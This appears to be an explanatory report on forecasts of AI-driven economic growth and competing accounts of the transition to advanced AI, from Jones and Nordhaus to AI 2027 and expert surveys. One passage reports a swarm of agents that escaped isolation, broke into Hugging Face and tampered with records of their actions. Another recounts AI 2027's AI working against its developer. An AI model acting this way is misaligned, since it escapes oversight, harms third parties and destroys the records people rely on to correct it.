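Charles Jones now puts more emphasis on what slows the process down. In *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), he compares the economy to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. A desktop computer today has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive. Computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert.

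The arithmetic of the drug trial also applies here. Software accounts for about 2% of US output. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, unlimited software would raise output by only about 2%.

| Share of the economy's tasks in unlimited supply | Output rises at most |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02-fold |
| 50% | 2-fold |
| 90% | 10-fold |
| 99% | 100-fold |

Jones argues that growth will accelerate greatly only after machines take over the vast majority of weak links, because most of the gain comes from the last few tasks. Even so, if half of all tasks became free within a decade, output could double, growing about 7% a year. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reads Jones as expecting much smaller effects in the medium term.

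How soon the large gains arrive depends on the speed of automation. Jones and Tonetti's preliminary paper *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) found that machines' productivity at a given task has risen at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. Automation therefore helps mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving workers to quickly improving machines. Jones and Tonetti estimate that this accounts for around half of past US growth (Markus' Academy, *Past Automation and Future AI*, 2026).

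Their forecasts cover a wide range. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites a scenario from the paper in which AI makes output 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable only after 2100. In the fastest scenario, in which every task improves as quickly as computer chips did under Moore's law, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, expects automation to come sooner and argues for growth of at least 30% by then. People who accept the economics of weak links can therefore still disagree widely about the next 15 years.

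Epoch AI's *GATE* model (2025) lets users explore such disagreements. In it, investment in chips and research increases effective computing power, which automates more tasks and raises output. Part of the extra output funds further investment. The model also includes the costs of expanding quickly, limits on energy, and fixed inputs such as land.

However, GATE does not distinguish physical tasks from mental ones, so a user cannot see what happens if AI can do programming long before plumbing. It also assumes that a single planner chooses investment for everyone's benefit, which leaves out most of the conflicts that slow real projects. It could also understate growth, because it omits productivity growth from sources other than AI. It is more useful for tracing the effects of an assumption than for forecasting.

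### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus defined a singularity as economic growth above 20% a year and searched US statistics for signs that one was approaching. A journal published a later version in 2021.

In his model, people produce goods with labour and "information capital", such as computers and software, which improves rapidly. If information capital can easily replace labour (an elasticity of substitution above 1), it accounts for a growing share of production and growth accelerates. If the elasticity is below 1, labour remains a bottleneck and better computers eventually make almost no difference. In one simulation, with an elasticity of 1.25 and information capital improving by 10% a year, growth becomes explosive after about 70 years.

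Nordhaus first tested whether consumers shifted their spending towards the products whose prices fell fastest. Across 89 categories from 1929 to 2012, the share they spent on those products fell slightly, which slowed growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. He then ran six tests on production.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | The elasticity is near 1, and could be on either side | Ambiguous |
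| Productivity growth is rising | It peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year from 2000 to 2014 | Negative |
| Capital receives a growing share of income | Its share has risen by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive, about 100 years away |
| Capital grows ever faster than output | It has grown slightly more slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital is a growing part of all capital | Its share is rising, especially because of intellectual property such as software | Positive, more than 100 years away |
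| Industries outside information technology show hidden gains from it | Their productivity has not risen rapidly across the board | Negative |

The last test addresses the claim that official statistics miss the benefits of digital technology. If computers were improving much faster than these statistics show, the industries that use them should have unexplained gains in productivity. According to *Are we approaching the singularity?*, an online discussion of the paper, Nordhaus also found that wage growth was slowing and that the price of capital other than computers was falling only slowly.

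Newer data allow a rough repeat of two tests. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put labour's share of income in business outside farming at 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its records began in 1947. Nordhaus's method counts the rest as capital's share, which was therefore about 46%. In his simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital's share passes 80%. At his rate of increase, capital's share would reach 80% in about 2097, almost the same date as before.

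The productivity test looks a little better for the singularity than it did in 2017. Output per hour in the same sector has grown by about 2% a year since 2019, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle. But that is close to the average since 1947, and growth was nearer 3% during the computer boom around 2000. Output per hour rose at an annual rate of nearly 5% in the third quarter of 2025, but quarterly figures vary too much for one to mean much. Nordhaus used total factor productivity rather than output per hour, so these figures are not an exact update.

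The tests are good evidence that no economic singularity was under way, but the long waiting times are much less reliable. Nordhaus extended the capital share in a straight line, although in his own model it rises faster as information capital accumulates. Robin Hanson pointed out in *Failed Singularity Model*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that the model has a constant rate of innovation. The model therefore leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up research. Most importantly, the elasticity reflects what past machines could do. A machine that can do a whole job might replace workers far more easily than earlier computers did, and data from before its invention could not show this.

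### Local bursts

The economist Noah Smith doubts that steady improvement in AI will produce a steady rise in output. In a November 2026 post on his blog, Noahpinion, he argued that a technology usually has little effect until it becomes useful enough to adopt. Productivity then rises quickly but briefly in the places that adopt it. He called these episodes "little local Singularities" and cited studies of electrification and computer-controlled machines.

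Electrification also took decades to speed up productivity growth. Electric motors provided about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and more than half by 1919. Factory productivity grew by less than 1% a year over those two decades, then by about 5% a year in the 1920s, after owners had redesigned their buildings and production lines around the motors.

The effect of such bursts on a whole country's growth depends on whether they coincide. Suppose an economy consists of twenty equal industries, and AI doubles each one's productivity over five years. If the industries take turns, AI adds about 0.7 percentage points a year to growth for a century. If all twenty double together, growth is about 15% a year for five years. AI is more likely than electric motors to produce simultaneous bursts, because one improved model can be useful in many industries at once. But industries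 differ in their regulations, equipment and need for physical work, which could spread the bursts out.

Firms are still early in adopting AI. In US Census Bureau surveys, the share of firms using it to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% two years later. The Bureau then broadened the question to cover any business function, and the figure was about 18% at the end of 2025. Such surveys count a shop that uses a chatbot to write advertisements the same as a company that has reorganised all its work around AI, so they are a poor measure of how much firms benefit.

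Even large benefits could be hard to see in national statistics at this stage. If AI made firms that produce a fifth of national output 5% more productive in one year, national productivity would rise by 1%, which is within its normal variation. The national figures have been ordinary so far, which shows that AI has not transformed the economy but doesn't rule out large effects on individual firms.

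Current adoption rates are also a poor guide to how fast later changes could happen. They measure how quickly existing firms fit AI into work designed for people, and much of the delay comes from retraining staff and changing procedures. If AI became able to run a business with hardly any staff, new companies could compete with the old ones without waiting for them to reorganise. This could happen quickly in software or accounting, but a new steel producer would still have to build a steelworks.

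## How do contemporary accounts of the transition differ?

Recent accounts of the transition to advanced AI range from decades of gradual adoption to superintelligence within a year. Most writers agree that AI will keep improving, but they disagree about how much it will speed up its own development and how soon this will affect anyone outside the companies that build it.

### AI as a normal technology

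*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes the most gradual transition. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which they consider "normal" even though both transformed the world. In a guide published in September 2025, they stressed that "normal" does not mean minor or predictable.

*AI as Normal Technology* describes AI as affecting the world in stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, individuals start using the products, and organisations eventually change how they work. In a talk of the same name, Narayanan used software as an example. Language models are the method, and AI code editors are a product. Early adopters use these tools to make simple apps, and in the final stage software might be tailored to every user.

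The last stage is usually the slowest. In fields where mistakes can kill people, Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to lag decades behind what AI can do. One of their examples is hospital software for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it. After a failure like that, a hospital has good reason to test the next product slowly.

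Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in charge, with more and more jobs consisting of telling AI systems what to do and checking the results. They regard superintelligence as "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They argue that humans owe their power over the world mostly to technology rather than to their brains, and that AI adds to that technology. This argument holds as long as people use AI as a tool, but it is less reassuring for a system that pursues its own plans for weeks, because the system would then hold some of that power.

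The argument about adoption is strongest for products that outsiders must trust before using. An AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as training ends, without approval from a customer or regulator. Slow adoption in hospitals is therefore no reason to expect slow progress in AI research, and METR found an acceleration at Anthropic in this kind of internal use.

### Altman's gentle singularity

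Sam Altman's 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity" predicts that superintelligence will arrive soon but gradually. He wrote that "the takeoff has started", and TechRadar quotes his remark that "the singularity happens bit by bit".

Altman described several self-reinforcing loops. AI helps researchers build better AI, and might let them do a decade's research in a year or even a month. Revenue from AI pays for more data centres. Robots could eventually run the supply chains that produce more robots and data centres. As this happens, the cost of intelligence would fall towards the cost of the electricity it uses, so energy would become the main physical limit. Altman also wanted companies to solve the alignment problem before making superintelligence widely available. Solving it means making AI systems reliably do what people want over the long term.

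Sam Altman expected whole classes of jobs to disappear, but thought people would find new things to do in a much richer world. He predicted that people in the 2030s would "still love their families, express their creativity, play games, and swim in lakes", a passage that Absolutely Agentic's *WTF is the Gentle Singularity?* quotes with some disbelief.

In Altman's account, the transition feels gentle because an exponential curve always looks steep ahead and flat behind, so each new wonder soon becomes routine. That is true if the percentage growth rate stays constant, but the feedback loops he describes would raise it. Someone used to a year's progress per year would surely notice a decade's progress in a month. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, made the more basic objection that Altman was trying to convince readers that everything would be fine, when by default it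 would not be.

In July, Fortune (2026) reported that Altman was thinking, for the first time in more than a decade, about what comes after superintelligence.

### Amodei's compressed century

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described faster change with firmer limits in his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". He imagined AI systems smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, with millions of copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He used the phrase again in a more worried essay in January 2026.

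Amodei then asked how much such a country could achieve, given that research needs more than thinking. Cells take time to grow, some data do not exist, and laws and habits change slowly. He estimated that biology could make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which he called the "compressed 21st century". This is about the pace that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect for technology as a whole, which they call a "century in a decade".

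He reasoned that a small number of discoveries drive most progress in biology, and that scientists could often have made them much earlier. They had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took about 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. More researchers, or better ones, might have seen the possibility sooner.

Amodei hoped that people would be free of most diseases and might live twice as long. He was less sure about work. People could keep earning for a while by doing whatever AI did relatively badly, but eventually the economy might need a different way to distribute income.

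Amodei's 2024 essay starts from the country of geniuses and gives little attention to AI systems that build their own successors. By September 2026, that process had become one of his two main worries. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI.

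Amodei also worried about a July incident involving about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with records of their actions. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

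He proposed putting independent evaluators inside every leading AI company, getting companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the pace of progress, and trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it to improve alignment. He still believed AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years.

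In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing laws that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still rejected a complete pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

### DeepMind's four routes to superintelligence

Researchers at Google DeepMind were less willing to commit to a pace. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) asked how artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a system that matches the median human on most cognitive tasks, might lead to artificial superintelligence (ASI). To count as ASI, a system would have to reliably do better on a problem in a year or less than tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts could in ten years with the technology of 2010.

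They described four routes, which could operate at the same time:

- Companies could scale up AGI with more computing power.
- Researchers could discover a new approach to AI.
- Large numbers of AI agents could together achieve what no single one can.
- AI systems could improve themselves recursively.

All four benefit from growth in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, companies spend about 2.5 times as much, and algorithms become about three times as efficient. Multiplying these gives 11.25, which Genewein and colleagues round down to ten. Ten more years of tenfold growth would increase effective compute 10 billion-fold, enough to run more than one copy of every AI system running today for each person on Earth.

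The effect of the extra computing power on capability is much harder to predict. If each equal step in capability takes ten times as much effective compute as the last, tenfold annual growth in effective compute gives one step a year. If capability rises in proportion to effective compute, it also grows tenfold a year. Genewein and colleagues thought either outcome, or anything between them, was possible, and that recursive self-improvement might make growth faster still.

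Genewein and colleagues listed sources of friction that include shortages of data and money and the growing difficulty of research. A less familiar one comes from an argument by the computer scientist Neil Lawrence. People can communicate only slowly, so they have to compress what they know into abstract ideas, while machines can exchange huge amounts of data and may never need to form such ideas. Training on human writing passes on many human abstractions, but Genewein and colleagues were unsure whether that would be enough.

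The sources of friction would affect the routes differently. A shortage of money or chips would directly slow scaling, for example, but might encourage researchers to look for a new approach.

AI could transform the economy by becoming cheaper, even if it never became more capable. Genewein and colleagues estimated that the computing cost of a given piece of AI work will fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. They called the result "cognitive industrialization", by analogy with mechanical industrialization. The estimate depends on efficiency continuing to improve at its recent rate.

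Genewein and colleagues suggested that people prepare for a series of transformative changes instead of a single jump when AGI arrives. They left open how thriving humans fit into the picture, a question they called more important and more difficult than the ones they tackled.

### The September 2026 warning

Chan and colleagues focused on the fourth route. Chan's co-authors include Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that they wrote in a personal capacity.

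Their mechanism is the feedback loop described earlier, in which AI researchers make software more efficient, allowing more of them to run. If AI matched expert researchers at today's running costs, one company's computers could do the work of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands of people that leading companies employ. Chan and colleagues expect this workforce to grow 100-fold over months or years if the current pace of improvement continues. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

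One analysis focuses on software because chip factories take years to build. Past data from three areas of AI research suggest that when research effort doubles, software efficiency doubles between 1.2 and 1.9 times. If this pattern held after AI research was fully automated, and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

The computing power that experiments need is perhaps the most uncertain of the bottlenecks that might prevent this. The limited evidence suggests that software alone cannot cause an explosion if experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs, but it might if researchers can learn enough from small experiments. Chan and colleagues said that nobody has the data to settle this.

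Chan and colleagues thought an explosion could bring medical cures forward by years or decades, but also that dangers could grow faster than defences. For example, AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people must manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person at a time. They also warned that a small group could use its lead in AI to escape the usual checks on power, or that humans could lose control of AI, which at worst might mean extinction.

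The paper claims only that an explosion might happen, and its authors' standing does not make its estimates more certain. Some tentative extrapolations suggest that AI will be able to carry out months-long AI research projects by mid-2028.

### AI 2027

"AI 2027", published in April 2025, presents a similar mechanism as a story with dates. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional company that uses each of its models to help develop the next.

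AI 2027 describes a scenario in which AI speeds up research at a fictional company called OpenBrain. In early 2026, AI assistants make the company's progress in algorithms 50% faster. By March 2027 its AI systems surpass the best human programmers, but progress is only about four times as fast as without AI, because programming is just one part of research. By September OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of an AI researcher called Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. Progress in algorithms is also about 50 times as fast, limited by a shortage of computing power for experiments.

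The company then learns that Agent-4 may be working against it, and the story splits into two endings. In one, OpenBrain keeps going because a Chinese rival is only months behind. Superintelligent systems gain the trust of both governments and build a robot economy, then kill nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. In the other, a committee votes to slow down, and researchers replace Agent-4 with systems whose reasoning they can follow. People survive and become rich, but a very small group controls the superintelligence.

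The story's main strength is that it shows how one step would lead to the next and which steps involve a human choice. But its precision can make it seem more certain than it is. Each month's events depend on those of earlier months, so a delay anywhere postpones everything that follows.

### The Age of Em

Robin Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em* describes the fastest economic growth of all, although nobody in it becomes much more intelligent than a very talented human. The book is about "ems", computer emulations of particular human brains. Making them requires detailed brain scans, good models of how each type of brain cell works, and cheap, fast computers. Hanson expected all three within about a century.

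Once ems (emulated human brains) exist, companies can copy workers as easily as software. Hanson expected most ems to be copies of a few hundred exceptionally productive people. Competition between so many copies would push wages down to about the cost of running an em. A typical em would think around a thousand times as fast as a human, so it would experience more than 80 years in a calendar month. Many copies would exist only for a short task, then end or retire to a slower speed.

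With no shortage of workers to limit growth, the economy in Hanson's scenario doubles about every month, which would make it roughly 4,000 times as large in a year. Only physical limits remain, such as how fast factories can make computers and how well crowded em cities can cool them. Hanson thought this age might last only a year or two before something else replaced it.

Ordinary humans would no longer be able to compete for jobs. They would live away from the em cities on income from property and investments, whose value would grow with the economy. People who owned nothing would depend on charity or the state.

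Hanson assumed that brain emulation would arrive before other kinds of human-level AI. Progress in machine learning since 2016 makes that order look unlikely. His argument about wages depends less on emulation, because any machine that could do a person's whole job and was cheap to copy would compete with workers as emulations would.

### The accounts compared

| Account | Mechanism | Pace | Main limit | Place of humans |
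|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal technology | Companies turn AI methods into products, which organisations adopt | Decades | Adoption | In charge, with much of their work spent controlling AI |
| Gentle singularity | AI, investment and robots reinforce themselves | Gradual, but with very large changes by the 2030s | Energy and alignment | Similar private lives, more wealth and different jobs |
| Compressed century | Millions of expert AI systems do research | 50–100 years of biology in 5–10 years | Experiments, data and institutions | Healthier and longer-lived, with an uncertain role in the economy |
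| DeepMind's four routes | Scaling, new approaches, groups of agents and self-improvement | Uncertain, perhaps a series of rapid changes | Uncertain | Left open |
| September 2026 warning | AI researchers improve AI and so multiply | Possibly years of AI progress in months | Perhaps computing power for experiments | At risk of losing control |
| "AI 2027" | AI researchers improve AI during a race with China | Nine months from automated programming to superintelligence | Computing power for experiments | Extinct, or ruled by those who control the AI |
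| *The Age of Em* | Companies copy emulated workers | Economy doubles monthly | Making and cooling computers | Retired, living on investments or support |

### The assumptions behind the differences

Narayanan and Kapoor differ from the others largely over whether adoption or capability sets the pace of change. If adoption does, a sudden advance in AI changes little at first because people still have to learn how to use it, whereas if capability does, better AI can do much of the adapting itself. Both can matter. In DeepMind's account, companies would have years of work putting cheaper AI to use even if it stopped getting smarter.

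The accounts also differ on whether AI can fully automate its own research. "AI 2027" depends on full or nearly full automation. Altman's account and Amodei's 2024 essay do not, because AI that speeds up human scientists is enough for much of what they describe. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier. The remaining work probably includes the hardest parts. The same paper notes that GPT-6 fails at some debugging tasks that OpenAI's experienced researchers can complete.

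Progress outside computing depends partly on how much physical experimentation research needs. Amodei's tenfold speed-up in biology implies that experiments and other delays take up no more than about a tenth of the time research takes now. If they take up a quarter, his 5 to 10 years bring only 20 to 40 years of progress at the present rate. Amodei thought medical trials were slow largely because most new drugs barely work. Treatments with large, obvious benefits can be tested faster and on fewer patients. That would shorten trials of cures for deadly diseases, but would help much less with drugs that slow ageing, whose effects take years to show.

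Finally, the writers disagree about whether institutions can slow the process. Hospitals and regulators already slow adoption without trying to, but few existing rules affect how a company uses AI in its own research. Amodei doubts that governments can keep up. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that he therefore wanted companies to agree on voluntary standards while governments prepared laws.

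Other company leaders supported him, but governments were less keen. Alberto Romero reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused to slow down and that China's leadership dismissed the call as a Cold War tactic. The two countries have since agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but does not limit how fast anyone develops AI.

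Rules may also prove weak. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supported most of Amodei's proposals but doubted that the audits would be hard for companies to game. He added that evaluators were not getting the full employee-like access that Anthropic and OpenAI had promised, because the companies wanted to protect their intellectual property. Institutions have so far shown that they can partly observe AI research from the inside, but not that they can slow it down.

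### Turning "AI 2027" into normal technology

Most of the difference between Narayanan and Kapoor's account and that of Kokotajlo and his colleagues comes from their assumptions about whether "strong AGI" will arrive soon. In a joint article for *Asterisk* magazine in November 2025, Kapoor, Narayanan, Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until strong AGI arrived, and that if companies developed and deployed strong AGI in the near future, it would not be normal.

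In "AI 2027", AI takes over programming in March 2027 and progress becomes four times as fast. Progress could never get faster than that, however fast programming became, if people still had to choose the experiments and interpret the results, and this work took a quarter of the time that research used to take. Agent-4 would then not arrive in September. The speed-up would probably fade as ideas got harder to find, and OpenBrain's models would reach the world as products that need human direction. Hospitals, banks and factories would adopt them over decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

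The explosion returns if AI can also choose and interpret the experiments. Human judgement then no longer limits OpenBrain, and progress can speed up until the company runs short of computing power. Narayanan and Kapoor could still be right about hospitals and regulators, but that would not slow OpenBrain, because it uses its AI in its own research. By the time outsiders have to decide whether to adopt the technology, it is already superintelligent and can do most of the work of adapting to them. Governments could still refuse to let it build a robot economy, but in "AI 2027" they allow it because each fears that the other will build one first.

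## When is it expected, and how well have earlier forecasts done?

In the latest large survey of AI researchers, the combined forecast gives an even chance that by 2042 machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. A question about occupations instead of tasks in the same survey produced a date of 2098, so a forecast date for human-level AI means little unless the reader knows which question the researchers answered.

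According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the research project AI Impacts, which runs the survey, collected these answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. The project invited researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, and about 10% replied. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. The answers also came before almost all the evidence that AI is speeding up its own development.

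| Survey | Respondents | Even chance for every task | Even chance for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked experts when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It also asked when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply. Both questions are about what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

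The two answers are inconsistent. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. In 2024 it was 56 years later. Different people answered the two questions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves, but a gap this large has appeared in every edition. AI Impacts does not know why. Perhaps people considering a particular job, such as a surgeon's, notice difficulties that they overlook when considering "tasks" in general.

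The dates are also not typical answers, because AI Impacts fitted a curve to each respondent's three pairs of years and probabilities and then averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 data, pooled the two questions, and found a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This 55-year range summarises what researchers believed more fairly than either 2047 or 2116.

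Earlier surveys used easier definitions. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked about machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and the median answer was an even chance by about 2040–2050. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, mistakenly attributes this easier definition to the AI Impacts survey. The two surveys' dates look similar, but a machine could meet Müller and Bostrom's definition and still be far from meeting the AI Impacts one.

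### What researchers think of an intelligence explosion

AI Impacts also asked about a version of Good's argument. In this version, if AI does nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the 2016 answers.

| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | 2016 | 2023 |
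|---|---|---|
| 81–100% | 12% | 9% |
| 61–80% | 17% | 20% |
| 41–60% | 21% | 24% |
| 21–40% | 24% | 24% |
| 0–20% | 26% | 23% |

In both years, 29% of respondents thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was clearly more likely right than wrong. That share did not grow even though the forecast date for machines that can do every task moved 14 years earlier over the same period.

They mostly doubted that the change would be fast. Other respondents in 2023 assumed that machines could already do every task, and estimated the chance of a dramatic rise in the rate of technological progress, for example tenfold. The median answer was 20% within two years and 80% within thirty. For machines "vastly better than humans at all professions", the medians were 10% and 60% over the same periods, though a machine that was no more capable than humans but vastly cheaper would also count as better.

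*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at AI companies, although 20 of the 25 listed automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. Company researchers' access to unreleased models is a reason to give their views more weight, but they also chose to work at these companies and often own shares in them, which is a reason to discount those views.

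A newer poll is harder to interpret. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in early October 2026. About 22% thought that artificial general intelligence already existed, and 26% thought that recursive self-improvement did. Even with a random sample, each figure could easily be wrong by eight percentage points. But the answers show that researchers now disagree about whether these developments have already happened, as well as about the future.

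### Forecasting panels and platforms

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the April and May 2026 round. It defines AGI as a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

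The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. People often quote these years without the condition. The median expert's forecasts imply an even chance of AGI only by the late 2050s, because they include a 20% chance that it won't arrive this century.

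The panel also rated how important AI will be by 2040. Experts thought AI would most likely be a "technology of the century", like electricity. On average, they gave an 11% chance to the top level, which the scale compares to the rise of humans. That level is probably the panel's closest equivalent to a singularity. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) noted that the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' claims about imminent superintelligence.

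The Forecasting Research Institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, in which AI would compress years of research into days or weeks. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) pointed out that panelists had instead estimated what share of the panel would say in 2030 that reality was closest to the rapid scenario. Reality could be closest to that scenario and still fall well short of it. The institute corrected its report, according to a discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

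Forecasters on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, expect much earlier dates. On 26 July 2026, the site showed October 2032 for the "first general AI system", with about 1,900 forecasters, and August 2028 for a "weakly general" one. To count as the first general AI system, a single system must pass a long Turing test, do well on exams and programming problems, and assemble a model car. These criteria include some physical skill but don't test whether the system can hold a job.

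The AI Futures Project, which published "AI 2027", forecasts when AI will fully automate programming. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo's central estimate was about 2028 and Eli Lifland's was about 2030. Their co-author Scott Alexander forecast a broader milestone in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He gave an even chance that by 2034 AI would be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He forecast adoption separately, and gave an even chance that AI would be doing half of those jobs within ten years of being able to do 90% of them. On his figures, the change in employment might not come until the 2040s.

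| Forecast | Milestone | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | AI fully automates programming | about 2028 or 2030 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes a fixed set of tests | 2032 |
| Scott Alexander | AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines can do every task | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI beats top professionals at non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
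| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation | 2098 |

Differences in definition don't explain all of this spread. The panel's milestone excludes physical work, yet its date is later than the one AI Impacts found for a milestone that includes every task. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five groups of forecasters and found that all of them had shortened their estimates in recent years and that none seemed especially reliable.

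### Dates that have passed and dates still open

| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon | 1965 | Machines can do any human work within 20 years | Failed |
| I. J. Good | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more probably than not, by 2000 | Failed |
| Vernor Vinge | 1993 | Superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Open |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 1996 | Singularity in 2021 | Failed |
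| Ray Kurzweil | 1999 | Human-level AI by 2029 | Open |
| Ray Kurzweil | 2005 | Singularity by 2045 | Open |

Von Foerster's date of November 2026 has also passed, but it concerned population.

*Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) describes a poll that the AI researcher Donald Michie took at a lecture series in 1972. Most respondents thought that something like human-level machine intelligence was at least 50 years away, which has turned out to be right. The famous early forecasts were more optimistic, but they came from the people most willing to publish a date, so judging the whole field by them makes it look more wrong than it was.

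The open forecasts will be hard to settle unless people agree on a test. Kurzweil tied his 2029 date to the Turing test, in which a judge talks by text to a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $20,000 that a machine would pass by the end of 2029. The bet requires two-hour interviews. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, but the conversations lasted only five minutes.

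Kurzweil's 2045 date has no comparable test. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he said that the machine intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. The only way to measure that is to count calculations, and enough computers could reach the number without being very intelligent.

### Grading Kurzweil

Kurzweil's shorter-range forecasts are easier to check. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes the world of 2009 in detail. In 2010 he divided the description into 147 predictions and graded them himself.

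| Kurzweil's grade | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Entirely correct | 115 |
| Essentially correct | 12 |
| Partially correct | 17 |
| Wrong | 3 |

He counted the first two rows as successes, which gives the figure of 86% that his admirers usually quote.

Stuart Armstrong, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, organised an independent check in 2013. He split the same material into 172 statements, and volunteers rated each one on a five-point scale from true to false. The volunteers judged roughly as many statements right as wrong. Armstrong thought this a good result for forecasts ten years ahead, since many of the statements would have seemed unlikely in 1999. He repeated the exercise in 2020 with 105 statements about 2019 and 34 volunteers, who rated more than half of the statements plainly false.

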